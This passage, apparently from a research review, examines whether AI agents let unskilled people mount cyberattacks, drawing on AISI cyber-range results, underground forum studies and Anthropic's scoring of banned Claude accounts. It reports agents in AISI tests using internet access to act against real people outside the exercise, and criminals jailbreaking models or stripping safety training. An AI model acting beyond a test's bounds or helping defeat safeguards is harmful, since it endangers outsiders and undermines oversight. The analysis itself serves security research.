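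Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. An agent can write the attack code that script kiddies used to need from someone else. They also saw one model use progress that another model had left on a target, which saved time and money. A company that doesn't fully clean up after one intruder may therefore make the next one's job easier. Investigators would also find it harder to work out which intruder did what.

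### AISI's simulated company networks

Besides small capture-the-flag challenges, AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where the agent must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a planted 32-step attack route. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

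In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

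AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting without any login details. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run.

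| Range | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not completed | About $85 per attempt |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Stalled after step 11 on average | About $46 per attempt |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
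| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | $429 per solve (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | $168 per solve (median) |

The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). RAND's scale allows up to $1,000 for an amateur's operation, and the median solve with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about a sixth of that.

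A beginner could therefore afford to run such an attack but may not be able to get access to the model. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security help, and that it vets anyone who wants broader access. Novices are the least likely to pass that vetting and probably the least able to bypass the safeguards.

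Open-weight models could remove this barrier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if that lag held, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the big jumps that closed models have made since April. The cheapest model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 per attempt at The Last Ones but did not get as far as an older closed model that was already behind the leaders.

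To solve Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is close to the specialist work that Irregular named as the bottleneck for skilled attackers. AISI noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results, so expertise may still add something. But it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test can't show which tier of attacker would gain more from such a model.

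Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model against current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30 per cent on the medium ones, up from 15 per cent.

### Passive targets and active defenders

The main objection to all these tests is that nobody was defending the targets. Sperisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that AI may also help defenders, which tests of attack alone cannot measure. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI agent responded to alerts, so its results don't show whether a model could stay unnoticed. An agent that experiments on hardened services for 15 hours probably sets off many alerts, and a competent security team would have most of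 a day to act on them.

The range was unrealistic in other ways, some of which made the attack easier. A network misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of those services, so they effectively started with a foothold. Zorz also notes that AISI had turned off a Windows protection for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents less to navigate but fewer ways in. According to Thesis9, the next version will test attackers outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold.

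The models had no internet access, which probably made the attack harder for them than for a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents access in earlier tests to mirror an attacker's tools, but in a few runs agents used it to act against real people outside the exercise. AISI paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. Tests of the most capable agents may stay less realistic than real attacks, because making them realistic puts outsiders at risk.

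A few researchers have tested attacking agents against live opponents, though the defenders were AI agents too. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending agent that hardened machines and responded to intrusions during the attack. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defence cut the attacker's score from 100 per cent to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a corporate scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it captured by 45 per cent.

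These results show that an active defender can make a large difference, but they probably make the defence look better than it is. One of the strategies gave a single agent full control of every machine, which few companies would allow. On the two test networks, the attacker had only 60 minutes. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, and CYBER RANGES supplied the military and corporate scenarios. The defence also depended on the agent's judgement. In the corporate scenario, a smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

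An earlier contest between agents was more even. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), defending agents patched flaws 54.3 per cent of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 per cent of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints. Real companies face many such constraints. For example, a fix that takes a payment system offline may cost more than the intrusion it prevents.

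Skilled attackers probably regain their advantage over novices when a target is actively defended, even where agents have made the two groups equal on passive targets. A novice who supplies only the goal cannot judge whether the agent has raised an alarm or whether to stop. An experienced operator can choose a quieter target, limit what the agent does and withdraw in time. Neither contest tested this, because neither varied the skill of the person directing the attacking agent or put the agent against a human security team.

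## What underground forums show about criminals' use of AI

Underground forums, where criminals trade tools and advice, hold the largest record open to outsiders of how ordinary criminals have used AI. Researchers choose the task in a trial or test network, whereas criminals choose their own and can often buy a finished tool instead of building one with AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed the forum record up to December 2025 and found that AI had saved some time for people who could already program but had done little for beginners.

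### The CrimeBB archive

The researchers used CrimeBB, an archive that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre compiles from underground sites. It holds more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from more than 15 years, on subjects from stolen accounts to romance scams and cheating in video games. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language) and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Their list also contained everyday words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads probably had little to do with AI.

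Software then grouped the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. No AI topic drew more than 100 new threads in a month. The true figures are probably higher, because the software left many threads without a topic. In the researchers' check of six boards devoted to AI, it left out 43.7 per cent of the threads.

The main findings come from 3,203 threads that the researchers read by hand and more than 20,000 further discussions that one of them went through. They drew 600 of the threads at random across forums, dates and topics, and had a small open-weight model pick the other 2,603 by looking for talk of AI coding and hacking. The model's picks were longer and more detailed, but they would have been misleading on their own, because the model found the kind of talk its prompt described and missed other uses that were far more common. Security companies that search forums for AI terms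 probably get a similarly slanted sample.

### The Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues compared the posts with two imagined futures. In the more drastic one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person uses AI agents to run a whole criminal business with the output of a crew. Today that person might have to rent hacked machines from one seller, buy malware from another and pay a third to launder the money. Agents would take over most of this work, and someone could sell them as a package, a "crime-gang-in-a-box".

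In the milder future, Vibercrime, chatbots help people write code and handle simple administration. More beginners enter, and the market fills with poor tools whose makers do not understand their own code. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster and can maintain more projects at once, but criminals keep buying the same services from one another. The researchers saw faint signs of both futures in the posts, but concluded that even the idea of a rising "vibercriminal" might overstate what had happened so far.

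### Coding help for people who could already code

Forum members who praised AI mostly used it for ordinary programming, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. They used it instead of looking up error messages and copying code from help sites. One member had tried ten scripts for fetching email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others warned that users who cannot read code will not know which part is broken, so they cannot ask the chatbot for the right fix.

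Attempts to use AI for crime itself drew less praise. One member posted a method for using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to hide malware from antivirus software. Another replied that if this was the future of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware.

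Beginners had little use for coding assistants because they already had working scripts. Developers sell these scripts, or give them away once they become less effective. Someone who cannot check a model's output is better off with a script that other people have tested.

This seems to conflict with the RAND trial, in which novices appeared to gain more than technical participants. Even if novices did gain more, the settings differ. Trial participants faced puzzles that nobody sells solutions to, while a beginner on a forum can download a working tool and so has less to gain from AI.

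Hughes and colleagues also doubt that chatbots have become important teachers of hacking. New members come to the forums for company, status and a shared identity as well as knowledge, and a chatbot offers only knowledge. Members complained about AI-written posts, and many objected when some forum owners added chatbots to revive falling traffic. These social motives explain why chatbots had not drawn many new recruits by 2025. The explanation applies less to agents, because their users have less to learn.

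AI may also increase the number of skilled criminals by putting programmers out of work. From mid-2025, forum members worried more and more about losing programming jobs to AI. The researchers suggest that mass layoffs could push capable developers into crime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

### Spam, fraud and bots

AI helped most in schemes that earn very little per item and depend on volume. Forum members used it to fill ad-supported blogs, write e-books for sale and run social media bots. Platforms catch such schemes partly by looking for repeated patterns, and AI makes it easy to vary the text. Romance scammers used AI to chat with more victims at once. One scammer described answering victims with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on a video call with a live face swap.

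These schemes still took a lot of work. Bot operators had to pace their posts to look human, and bloggers had to edit the output so that search engines wouldn't downgrade it. Some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. AI was also shrinking their market. Bloggers blamed Google's AI summaries for taking away visitors, and scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them. Some went back to personal contact, which let them charge more. People who already knew how to run many accounts without getting banned were best placed to profit.

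Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than hacking. In 2023 one seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for $1 each. The researchers think the trade in these images suggests that safeguards on mainstream models had some effect, since customers would otherwise have made the images themselves.

### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots that they claimed to have freed from safety rules or trained on hacking material. WormGPT is the best known. The press and security companies paid these products a lot of attention, but Hughes and colleagues found mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future, and no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".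 The product ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download.

Later studies found little more. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted 109 mentions of WormGPT and four similar products among 373,024 posts and comments on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported that mentions of such chatbots fell by 8.7 per cent on 16 forums that researchers at the security company Bitsight followed from February to August 2026. In December, Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод*, reported on a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies under a headline about hackers who had paid for a dangerous AI and received an ordinary model.

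WormGPT did attract users. A breach of the service earlier in 2026 exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 of them. Signing up doesn't mean they carried out attacks, but it shows that many people were willing to try a criminal chatbot. Investigators can now look for these users.

Many criminals preferred to jailbreak mainstream models, which means wording prompts so that a model ignores its safety rules. Jailbreaking became harder from late 2024, when forum members reported that most methods stopped working within days or a week. Models that criminals ran on their own machines had safeguards that didn't change, but these models were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards work even when people can get around them, because the extra effort makes it hard to run a scheme at scale.

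That conclusion may not hold for long. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply during 2026 in Bitsight's data. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply, and some members remove the safety training themselves.

### Why crime sold as a service left AI less to do

The researchers attribute AI's small effect to the existing market for cybercrime services. Early hackers built their own tools. Later, some sold tools, but these were hard to use, and customers needed so much help that it became more profitable to run the tools for them and charge for the result. Criminologists call this cybercrime-as-a-service. Someone with almost no skill can now pay a service to knock a website offline. The barrier to entry had therefore fallen a long way before ChatGPT, so AI could lower it less.

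Programming is also a small part of most criminal businesses. Hughes and colleagues argue that success depends more on administration, customers and cashing out. Suppose a scheme takes 100 hours of work a month, with 10 spent on programming and 90 on replacing blocked accounts, answering customers and moving money. A coding assistant that halves the programming time would save 5 hours, while an agent that halves all the work would save 50.

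The argument explains why coding assistants changed little, but it implies that agents could change a lot if they can do the other 90 hours of work. In posts up to December 2025, the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents for such tasks, and nobody selling agents for them. Conti and Black Basta spent most of their staff time on similar routine work, so established crews have an obvious reason to try using agents for it.

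The argument also fits some crimes better than others. Services can supply nearly everything needed to knock a website offline or inflate a follower count. A ransomware customer can rent the malware, but someone still has to break into the victim's network and take control of it. RAND's experts thought amateurs were weak at this step, so AI has more room to help them there.

Hughes and colleagues also stress that criminals adopt new technology slowly, because they have no outside investors to pay for experiments and because police and rivals destroy many ventures early. A lack of change after three years is so only weak evidence about the next three. Companies' own use of AI may help criminals sooner. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers told industry "don't panic yet", but warned that poorly secured AI agents inside companies could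 open the way to severe attacks that take little skill.

### What open forums miss

The CrimeBB sample ends just before agents became good at hacking, and most of its posts concern chatbots and coding assistants. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent that solved the RAND challenges came out in 2026. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could change matters that year.

Their forums are also open to anyone, which leaves out closed crews and state teams. Outsiders know how Black Basta's members used ChatGPT only because someone leaked the gang's private messages. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), which covers January and February, reports that attackers in actual cases used detailed instruction files to make a coding agent carry out attacks, while forum members mostly typed requests into a chatbot.

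People who succeed may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that real successes would have produced guides, services and advertisements, since AI is fashionable and sellers need something to boast about. This is convincing for people who sell tools, but less so for people who use a method themselves, because they have nothing to gain from telling rivals and defenders about it. In 2023, a forum member argued that the few who succeed with AI-generated influencers avoid attention.

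AI companies can see some of these quieter users, and Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individual operators and state-sponsored teams. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, so they barely overlap with the CrimeBB posts, and Anthropic's analysts chose them as the most notable. Both accounts can be right if a small number of people learned to use agents well in 2026 while most forum members were still asking chatbots for help.

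### Forum studies from 2026

Sundriyal and colleagues published their study in November 2026, but their data end in January, so it mainly covers the same period again. They sorted nine Dread communities by the stage of fraud each one discusses, and counted posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI terms.

| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
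| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Members of the bank and laundering communities mentioned AI eight times, compared with about 184 if they had mentioned it as often as the hacking community did. The first mention in the bank community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after. Sundriyal and colleagues argue that these findings weaken the strongest claims that AI has opened cybercrime to everyone. They cannot tell whether AI is of little use at those stages of cybercrime, whether criminals are slow to adopt it, or whether criminals don't discuss such work in semi-public spaces.

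Bitsight's later data show more change. Between February and August 2026, mentions of AI agents and two related technical terms rose by 67 per cent. One seller on a restricted forum offered MONST3R-AI, an agent that searches a list of targets for weaknesses. The seller said it had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a claim Bitsight could not verify. In another post, a member demonstrated an agent that took a program apart, found a memory flaw and drafted a plan to exploit it. Hughes and colleagues had seen nothing comparable up to December 2025.

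Researchers at the British security company Sophos noticed a rise in offers to hire or partner with AI specialists from January 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes experienced recruiters on the forums looking for people to write AI prompts. The researchers also found sellers adding AI to the descriptions of familiar hacking tools, but did not check whether the products worked. One forum administrator announced a tool in almost the same words that someone else had posted on X the day before.

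Hughes and colleagues had expected that if AI was making a real difference, a secondary market of tools and services would appear. By mid-2026 one was beginning to form, with agents for sale and specialists for hire. There is still no reliable evidence that the buyers are succeeding. In June 2026, *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE's study of more than 7,400 posts, concluded that attacks still could not be fully automated.

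Flashpoint, an American company that sells threat intelligence, counted a 1,500 per cent rise in illicit discussion of AI between November and December 2025, according to Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* (2026). For the first half of 2026, it found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Such totals depend heavily on what a company collects and which words it counts, and a rise in discussion can come from news coverage or repeated advertisements. Flashpoint also found that much of the tooling had since disappeared from public view, which would make open forums a less reliable guide to criminals' use of AI in 2026 than in 2023.

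### The trade in stolen and resold AI access

The busiest AI trade on the forums is in access to ordinary commercial models. Much of it involves API keys, codes that let a program use a company's models and charge the cost to the key's owner. A buyer of MONST3R-AI pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and sets a spending limit, and the keys' owners are billed.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), written for the login security company Okta, reports that resellers offer access to AI services at 70 to 90 per cent below standard subscription prices. Some open accounts in bulk to collect free credits, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. A service called Poison Claude did this with $100 credits from Amazon's cloud business, and a configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. At one AI video company, Kirk's team logged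 more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses.

Other sellers deal in stolen logins. Their main source is infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and session tokens. Session tokens are small files that keep a browser logged in, and a thief with a valid one can often enter an account without a password or a second login factor. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected computers, which someone had released free on Telegram in August 2026. Anthropic session tokens were on 404 of the machines, about 7 per cent. Of the 561 different tokens, 164 had not expired. The data also contained 24 working API keys for AI services.

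Victims' bills give a rough idea of what stolen access to AI models is worth. A software architect was billed $25,000, and an organisation lost nearly $1 million. Thieves used a key belonging to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to consume about $600,000 of credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). That would cover about 3,500 runs at the $168 AISI paid for a median solve of its hardest range.

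Demand for Claude is strong enough to support frauds on the buyers. Anthropic's analysts describe a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, labeled GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. The scheme depended on a steady supply of buyers who wanted Claude in particular but could not easily tell when another model was answering.

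Many of the buyers are probably not attackers. Kirk thinks it highly probable that some live in China, where they cannot use the leading American models directly, and others may just want a lower price. The trade is therefore good evidence of demand for the best commercial models but much weaker evidence of demand for hacking. A stolen key gives attackers computing power at someone else's expense and makes their activity appear to come from the key's owner. Anthropic found several criminals who ran attacks this way.

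Cheap access does not remove a model's safeguards, so the people who benefit most are those who can already get past refusals. Some criminals want models that are not publicly available. Another Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, stole production keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It said it wanted to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

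## A year of banned accounts scored for risk

An AI company's logs record what criminals ask AI to do, rather than what they say about it in forum posts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June, analysed 832 Claude accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score and concluded that dangerous attackers now stand out much less by technical skill than by how they direct AI. If that is right, AI has probably made unskilled attackers more capable. But the study has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so its evidence on who gained is indirect.

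### How Anthropic sorted and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It summarized what each person had done and matched the attack methods in each summary to version 18 of the ATT&CK catalogue. ATT&CK lists specific techniques under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. The 13,873 matches covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

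The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecoms company, used the first eleven months of the same data, covering 793 accounts. It explains that a match could mean either that someone had Claude write code for a technique or that Claude carried out the technique itself. The totals therefore combine Claude's work as an assistant and as an agent.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds three parts.

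| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's intent is, their technical skill, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they tried to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the interface lets it automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of AI's part in the operation |

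Claude grades each person's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. The grade depends on how much expertise the work requires, how well the person handles it and whether their tools are custom-made.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case with one part missing still gets attention. If someone builds working malware with Claude but has not used it, the case might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying gives zero, and adding gives 60. Adding also flags an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a self-spreading exploit without meaning any harm. However, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so two accounts with 60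 points each may have done very different amounts of damage.

### Mostly preparation, rarely work inside a network

The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues think that using so many might have pointed to a well-resourced team five years earlier. Most of the work came before the attack.

| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
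| Developing tools or malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring method, which gives more points for more serious requests.

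It matters that few of the banned users were getting help with lateral movement, because amateurs are weak at this stage. These users may have lacked the ability to use such help, but there are other explanations. Someone who writes malware for sale never needs to enter a victim's network, an experienced intruder may prefer familiar tools, and Claude may have refused some requests.

The sample also leans towards heavy users, because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Someone who asked a chatbot two questions about malware would leave too little to analyse, unlike someone who ran a coding agent for days. This probably helps explain why 80 per cent of the accounts had misused Claude Code and why the median number of techniques is so high, and neither figure is a good estimate for criminals in general.

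### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

From roughly March to September 2025, 33 per cent of accounts scored as medium risk or higher. In the following six months, 56 per cent did. Guru and colleagues take this increase as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations with greater ease.

Nearly all of the increase must have come from accounts moving from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1 per cent of its 793 accounts, at most seven, rated high or critical. Anthropic's short summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives the increase to 56 per cent but not the share rated high or critical.

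People's requests changed much less than the scores. The median stayed at 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques were largely the same. Requests for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and requests for automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while requests for tool development fell by 12 per cent and for phishing, the use of deceptive messages, by 8.6 per cent. These shifts point towards work inside networks, but they are modest.

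A small rise in the average score can move many accounts across a threshold. If scores follow a bell curve with about two-thirds of accounts within 10 points of the average, a 6-point rise in the average would raise the share above the threshold from 33 to 56 per cent.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's safeguards got better at spotting intruders working inside networks, the company would have banned more of them even if their number had stayed the same. Its safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests, also supply part of the impact score, so an account that trips them is more likely both to be in the sample and to score highly. Guru and colleagues reply that they saw more low- and mid-skill users asking for help with live operations. This would be the study's most direct evidence that less skilled attackers are becoming more capable,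 but the researchers do not break the increase down by skill.

Anthropic sells the model and has a commercial interest in one of the study's conclusions, because if the usual signs of a dangerous attacker no longer work, companies that can read attackers' prompts become more important to defenders. This does not make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot check the scores, because Anthropic collected the data, designed the scale and had its own model grade the users.

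### What a correlation of 0.28 shows about skill

To see whether skilled users scored higher, Guru and colleagues took the skill grade out of the score and compared it with the remaining points. The correlation, r, was 0.28, where 0 would mean that skill didn't help predict the other points and 1 would mean that it predicted them exactly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in the other points that goes with skill, about 8 per cent.

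Skilled users tended to rate higher on the rest of the risk score, and with 832 accounts this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the tendency is weak. If skill and the rest of the score both follow bell curves, a user with above-average skill has about a 59 per cent chance of being above average on the rest, compared with 41 per cent for a user with below-average skill. An investigator who knew only a person's skill would often misjudge how worrying the case was.

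The correlation does not show that unskilled people gained as much as skilled ones, because the logs do not record how each person would have done without AI. For example, two hypothetical users could each score 50 points, excluding points for skill. One is a beginner who could have done none of the work alone, and the other is an experienced intruder who would have taken twice as long by hand. AI gave the beginner a new ability and saved the intruder time. Investigators are meant to consider which consequences stem from AI, but they have to guess what the person could have done alone.

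The true link between skill and risk may also be stronger than 0.28. Errors in the skill grades would pull the figure towards zero, and Claude could easily make them. For example, it might rate an expert who gives an agent short orders below a beginner who pastes in an elaborate prompt from a forum. The sample probably has a narrow range of skill too, since the best attackers are more likely to avoid a ban or to use models on their own machines. A narrow range weakens a correlation, which is why height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall.

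Guru and colleagues also re-ranked the accounts without the skill grade. The six highest-scoring accounts kept the same order, and the full ranking barely changed. This supports the ranking but gives little evidence about how important skill is, because skill shares 35 of the 100 points with three other items.

A comparison of techniques has the same weakness, since it doesn't measure how often attackers succeeded. Anthropic found that the least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20, counting any technique a user sought Claude's help with, whether or not it worked against a victim. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* took this as a sign that the two groups are getting harder to tell apart. The figures suggest that beginners now attempt nearly as wide a range of methods as experts, which would be a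 large change if they previously attempted only a few.

### Scaffolding as a new skill

Guru and colleagues expect requests for work inside networks to become so common that they no longer distinguish the most dangerous users. Those users will instead stand out for their scaffolding, which lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. Anthropic calls scaffolding the "more durable differentiator".

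The main evidence is a single case. GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let it run much of the operation. The case is a good argument against judging risk by the number of techniques, but it is weaker support for a general rule because Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the other 831 users built scaffolding or how those users scored.

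ATT&CK could not supply that count because it had no entry for such behaviour at the time. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October, adds techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible. Later studies may therefore be able to measure more of this behaviour, but their results will be hard to compare with those for the 2025 accounts. In April MITRE had also split defence evasion, the study's largest category, into two tactics.

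Building the scaffolding around a model can be seen as a new kind of skill. It involves deciding which tools the model can use, how to store what it finds, what it should do when a step fails and when a person should check its work. Those decisions take software engineering and some knowledge of how intrusions unfold, so they favour teams that have both. Access to an agent was clearly not enough to make someone high risk, since four-fifths of the banned users had Claude Code and very few of them scored at that level.

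The opposite view is that scaffolding makes unskilled attackers more capable, because it is only code and text, which people can copy. Guru and colleagues warn of a time when "low-skill actors can build, command, and operate expert-level harnesses" (harness is another word for scaffolding). The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within 12 months (Geller 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). In the rerun of the RAND trial, an ordinary coding agent with simple prompts solved every challenge, so a beginner may need no special scaffolding to attack undefended targets of that difficulty.

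The two views probably apply to different times. During the year that the study covers, building custom scaffolding for intrusions seems to have been a scarce skill, and the clearest example belonged to a state team. Unskilled attackers benefit once someone sells them scaffolding, as forum members had begun to do by mid-2026, or once standard agents no longer need it. Elite teams would then keep an advantage only while their own scaffolding was better than what anyone could buy or download. Anthropic may therefore be too confident in calling that advantage durable.

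### What Verizon found in the same accounts

Verizon examined whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods or familiar ones. ATT&CK lists known malware and hacking tools with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon counted how many of them could already do what people asked Claude for. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none.

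This suggests that AI was mostly helping people use methods attackers already knew, and Verizon concluded that defenders need to keep pace but not reinvent their defences. But it is weak evidence about how much AI can help the most skilled attackers, because the sample likely includes few of them and ATT&CK lists only known methods. Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, not novel.

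Verizon also compared these requests with its records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but its share of the ways attackers actually got in had barely changed over the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI can help less experienced groups write better in their victims' language without making organisations more likely to fall for the message. The comparison is imperfect because a share can stay flat while the total rises, and the breach records end in October 2025, four months before the account data does. It also leaves out fraud against individuals, where the forum evidence suggested AI was more useful.

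Software flaws are a greater worry. They accounted for 32 per cent of the AI-assisted entry techniques. In the breach records, they had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, at 31 per cent of cases, though Verizon does not claim that AI caused the change.

Verizon says that AI lowers the barrier for less sophisticated attackers but also "raises the tide for all attackers". It does not say which group gains more. Anthropic supplied and classified the account data, so Verizon's conclusions are not an independent check on Anthropic's. The breach records come from other sources, and they show that attackers can still succeed with familiar methods. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, so a beginner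 who can now use a well-known flaw competently has more than a month to find a victim who has not fixed it.

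## Criminals and a lone activist running large campaigns with agents

The banned accounts show what people asked Claude to do, but rarely what happened to the victims. Reports on individual campaigns also cover the victims, and several describe people outside the elite tier who attacked dozens or hundreds of organisations within weeks. It is harder to tell whether these people were unskilled, because the reports include little about what they could do before they had AI.

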